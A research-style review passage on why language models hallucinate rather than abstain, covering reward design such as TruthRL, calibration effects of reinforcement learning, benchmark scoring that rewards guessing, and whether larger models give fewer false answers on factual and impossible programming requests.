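Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a simple reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of

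p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 50%. A two-way reward, which gives abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers, encourages guessing, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

TruthRL samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is either wrong or an abstention, the three-way reward favours abstaining. A two-way reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the answers is right, both rewards favour that answer.

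Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it without letting it look anything up:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| RLHF | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

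The two-way reward produced the most right answers, but the model trained with it no longer abstained. TruthRL was 1.4 points less accurate than the original model but gave almost two-thirds fewer wrong answers. The conditional hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, fell from 74% to 27%. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer rather than from answering more questions correctly.

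Ordinary RLHF also reduced wrong answers on CRAG. Averaged over CRAG and three other tests, however, it raised wrong answers from 53.1% without further training to 57.8%, and lowered right answers from 32.1% to 20.7%. TruthRL averaged 20.5% wrong and 31.0% right on the same tests.

Developers can also build preference data around whether the model knows the answer. In reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, declining an unfamiliar question counts as the better response. In Wei and colleagues' tests, this method reduced Llama's average share of wrong answers to 34.7%, but it also reduced its share of right answers to 24.9%.

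The reward for abstaining controls the balance between caution and coverage. In a version of the experiment where the model could read retrieved documents, changing this reward gave the following results on CRAG. The second column follows from the expected-reward calculation:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
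| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for not answering from −0.5 to 0 removed many wrong answers and few right ones. Raising it further removed more right answers than wrong ones. Developers therefore have to decide how bad a false answer is compared with no answer, and the best choice may differ between a medical question and a pub quiz question.

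### Confidence after training on rewards

Training on rewards can damage calibration because the objective no longer asks a model to match frequencies. Suppose a model gives one date 60% and another 40%, and its first choice is right 60% of the time on questions like this. It is well calibrated. Now train it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The expected rewards are 0.2 for the first date and −0.2 for the second, so with β = 0.1 the best possible model gives the first date

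0.6 × e^2 / (0.6 × e^2 + 0.4 × e^−2) ≈ 99%

The model now assigns 99% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its most likely answer has not changed, so a test of accuracy alone might show no harm. This could help explain why GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning.

In TruthRL's experiments, before Llama was trained further, majority voting over several of its answers reduced errors and increased abstention, because disagreement between the answers reflected uncertainty. Fine-tuning on correct answers and training with a binary reward almost eliminated abstention, and voting then helped much less.

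The three-way reward also made Llama's outputs more confident, but fewer of its high-confidence answers were false. Llama was confident in many false answers even before this training, so training on rewards does not always start from a well-calibrated model. The analysis grouped answers by confidence for only one model on one kind of task, so it supports the idea that rewards can reduce confident errors but does not show that they restore calibration in general.

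### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. This makes it hard for a model to earn rewards through persuasive writing, but the model may get no reward for recognising that a problem has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that this training could cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

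They made unanswerable problems by removing or changing information in ordinary ones. In one problem about finding the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, they removed the statement that the list began at 1. After standard training, a model assumed that the list contained 18 numbers and answered 37. It should have declined to answer, because many answers were possible. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

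The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for declining them. The refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable questions were:

| Model | Mathematics, standard training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
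| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The change usually lowered accuracy on answerable mathematics problems by no more than 5 percentage points, although accuracy fell by up to 10 points on a competition test with only 40 problems. Training on mathematics also made the models better at refusing unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The smallest model learned much less, but it was also a specialised mathematics model, so size may not be the reason.

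This remedy mainly trains a model to recognize questions that have no answer, rather than answerable questions it is likely to get wrong. A question about the village schoolteacher's birthday has an answer, even if the model cannot supply it. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, declining an answerable question scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. If 10% of questions are unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, declining has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of correctly answering an answerable question is below about 11%. Under TruthRL's reward, that threshold is 50%.

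The high refusal rates also do not show that models declined only when they should. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that had become too cautious about ordinary factual questions could have scored just as well. TruthRL's evaluation covers this case because it counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same factual questions. Its results with a binary reward show that the loss of abstention is not specific to mathematics.

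## Whether larger models guess less when they do not know

Larger models usually recall more facts, so they face fewer questions they can't answer. Whether they decline those questions is a separate matter. The share of all questions that get a false answer depends on both:

false answers = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

Suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly and gives false answers to half of the rest, so it is wrong on 30% of all questions. A larger model that answers 70% correctly and gives false answers to half of the rest is wrong on only 15%, although it is just as likely to give a false answer when it lacks the correct one. If the larger model gives false answers to all of the rest, it is wrong on 30%, the same as the small model.

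### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so even a wild guess raises its expected score. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about will gain about three points and make about 997 false statements.

Penalties for errors change this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

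p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 need penalties of 1 and 9.

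Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive. TruthRL applied this principle during training, but here it applies to the tests developers use to compare finished models.

### Whether benchmarks keep models guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because popular benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained false statements. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and models, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh the other benchmarks.

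They illustrated this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9. At every penalty, answering twice now gave better scores than answering once. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero when they answered only once. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

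This experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a cautious method looks worthwhile, but not that leaderboards caused developers to build models that guess. Developers of the leading models face much the same benchmarks, yet their models abstain at very different rates, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. The training experiments with two-way rewards are better evidence that the incentive works as described, because the reward acted directly on the model and abstention disappeared.

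Another objection is that guessing is sometimes useful. Jackson and colleagues agree that scoring without penalties encourages models to invent facts, but point out that in other settings, such as writing a new software feature, an attempt can be worth making even if it might fail. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work. Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits every use, so they want tests to state the penalty openly. But users seldom state one when they ask a question, so developers would still have to choose a default level of caution.

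Some leaderboards already give credit for caution. The overall index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a 10% weight to accuracy on factual questions and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations, measured as one minus the conditional rate. Suppose a model answers what it knows and declines the remaining share u of the questions. Making one guess then raises its expected index score only if

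p > 1/(1 + 2u)

This threshold rises from 50% for a model that knows half of the answers to about 70% for one that knows 79%, because each error is a larger fraction of the fewer questions the model gets wrong or declines. The index therefore discourages wild guesses about facts, but only through a small part of the total score.

### Fewer evasive answers from larger models

The best-known evidence that larger models guess more comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They classified each reply as right, wrong or avoidant, and compared models of different sizes, with and without training to follow instructions.

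Larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers but avoided fewer questions. When they failed, they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than an evasive one. They still made mistakes on tasks that people considered easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

The result is weaker evidence about recognising ignorance than the paper's title suggests. An avoidant reply may not be an admission of ignorance, since a base model may simply drift off topic, much as the smallest GPT-3 gave uninformative answers on TruthfulQA. Some of the fall in avoidance may therefore come from models learning to address the question.

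The comparison across GPT models also does not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI changed the data and training methods between GPT-3 and GPT-4. LLaMA and BLOOM allow cleaner comparisons, since both include models of the same size with and without instruction training. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since begun to train models specifically to abstain.

### The current picture from AA-Omniscience

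AA-Omniscience measures knowledge separately from willingness to guess. Its net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When Jackson and colleagues launched the first version in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The Decoder reported that accuracy in the study correlated strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate did not. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than several much larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also beat larger versions of Kimi K2, because it gave false answers to only 51% of the questions it did not get right.

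Later results on the same version varied even more. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists rates from June 2026 for two large open-weight models, and Artificial Analysis later listed a 1-billion-parameter model with the lowest rate of all:

| Model | Total parameters | Conditional hallucination rate, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | About 1 billion | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 51% |
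| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |

The blog post argues that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never learned to say "I don't know" because they are so large. The table doesn't support that explanation, since GLM-5.2 is larger than Llama 3.1 405B but has a much lower rate. MiniCPM5-1B's low rate also doesn't mean that it is well informed.

The conditional rate also covers different questions for each model. If a larger model answers all the easier questions correctly, only the most obscure ones count towards its rate. These may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar, or they may lead the model to give a more familiar but wrong answer. A fairer test of the effect of size would compare models on questions that none of them can answer.

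In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 led the first version with an accuracy of 67% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the second with 79%, but scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the new scores. Artificial Analysis published some of the questions in version 1.1 and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

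Two of Google's leading models, Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning), have the lowest conditional rates on version 1.1, both listed at 4%. Tiny models are therefore no longer the only ones with very low rates.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a more precise figure that agrees with the rounded 4%, but presents this conditional rate as the rate at which the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so it gave false answers to at most 0.042 × 55% = 2.3% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gave false answers to about 12% of the same questions, despite answering more of them correctly.

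The article also compares the 4.2% with rates of 3.3% to 7% for summarising documents. Those rates come from a test with a different task and denominator, so they do not show whether Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable than the other models.

### When models can search the web

AA-Omniscience allows no tools, but many people use models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Models must cite sources for factual claims, and the benchmark checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. It counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination even if the claim is true, so its definition is broader than this report's.

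Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from roughly 60% to 30%, but the model still often cited real sources that did not support what it wrote. These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which uses short questions and counts only wrong answers.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find an answer. Some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, cannot be answered by searching.

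### Programming requests that nobody can satisfy

When a programmer asks a model to use a software package that does not exist, the right response is to point this out. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests and 91 similar but possible ones. Some of the impossible requests were for things that known theorems rule out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named plausible but invented packages, programming features or protocols.

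They counted a response as a hallucination if its code relied on something that didn't exist or claimed to do something impossible. This included code that followed a warning that the request might be impossible, which made up 19% of hallucinations. Another 66% gave no warning at all. The rates by model size were:

| Parameters | Models | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
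|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising invented names. Across individual models, the correlation between size and hallucination was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for invented names, though the latter was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

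A likely reason is that textbooks, lectures and forum posts repeat famous impossibility results many times, which gives a larger model more opportunity to store them, while almost no text states that a particular package does not exist. To reject an invented name, a model must have stored which names are real, or at least detect that this one is unfamiliar. Guo and Li's argument about filters suggests that this takes memory for every real package, and that even then some convincing fakes will be accepted as real.

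Models accepted nonexistent packages far less often when the name contained a visible clue. They accepted 14% of misspelled package names, but invented code for 94% of the nonexistent JavaScript packages whose names were spelled correctly. When asked to use one of these, "dotenv-vault-lite", DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for programmers to install the package.

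Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, compared with 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request appeared with only one wording, so some of this gap could come from differences between the requests themselves. Models were rarely too cautious, wrongly refusing only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled.

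Dasu and colleagues ran all the models with up to 32 billion parameters at 4-bit precision and the five larger ones at full precision, so some of the largest group's advantage may come from precision rather than size. The models also differ in age and training. Another language model judged most of the responses, although it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models provide a closer comparison because they share a training recipe. The 21-billion-parameter and 117-billion-parameter models both hallucinated on 46% of impossible requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but not on invented names (80% against 79%). However, their total sizes overstate the difference between them, since the smaller model uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and the larger uses 5.1 billion.

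In another pair, by contrast, the rate fell from 69% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, both at 4-bit precision. Size may therefore help in some families and not in others, but two pairs are too few to show which is more typical.

### What differences between similar models imply

If size determined how often a model guessed, models of similar size should guess about equally often. In Dasu and colleagues' tests, they did not:

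| Model | Parameters | Hallucinations on impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 37% |
| Granite 4.1 | 30 billion | 40% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 32 billion | 68% |

All five ran at 4-bit precision, so neither total size nor precision can explain a gap of 39 percentage points. Training is the most likely cause, but that includes the choice of pre-training text as well as any training to abstain. Qwen3-Coder also uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a reasoning model and had the highest rate of the five, so extra reasoning does not guarantee that a model guesses less.

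Longer reasoning may help in some cases. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on 31% of requests with invented names, far less than the other large models. But it reached its output limit without answering 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that were possible to fulfill. Five of the 28 still had no answer when the researchers raised the limit eightfold.

Changes between versions of commercial models also suggest that developers can change how often a model guesses without changing its knowledge much. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but their conditional hallucination rates were 88% and 50%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 39% to 23%. A large change in stored facts would probably have changed accuracy too, so the simplest explanation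 is a change in how readily the model answers.

Differences between developers are just as large. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% on that version and a conditional rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given their models different incentives to abstain, but neither company discloses its model's size, so a difference in size could also explain the gap.

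Li's size estimates do not solve this problem. They make cautious models look smaller, so using them to test whether small models abstain more would be circular.

A leaderboard entry may cover more than one model. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", meaning that another model can handle some requests. With search switched on, a product's error rate also depends on the search engine and on how well the model reads the results. Either can improve without the model getting better at recognising what it does not know.
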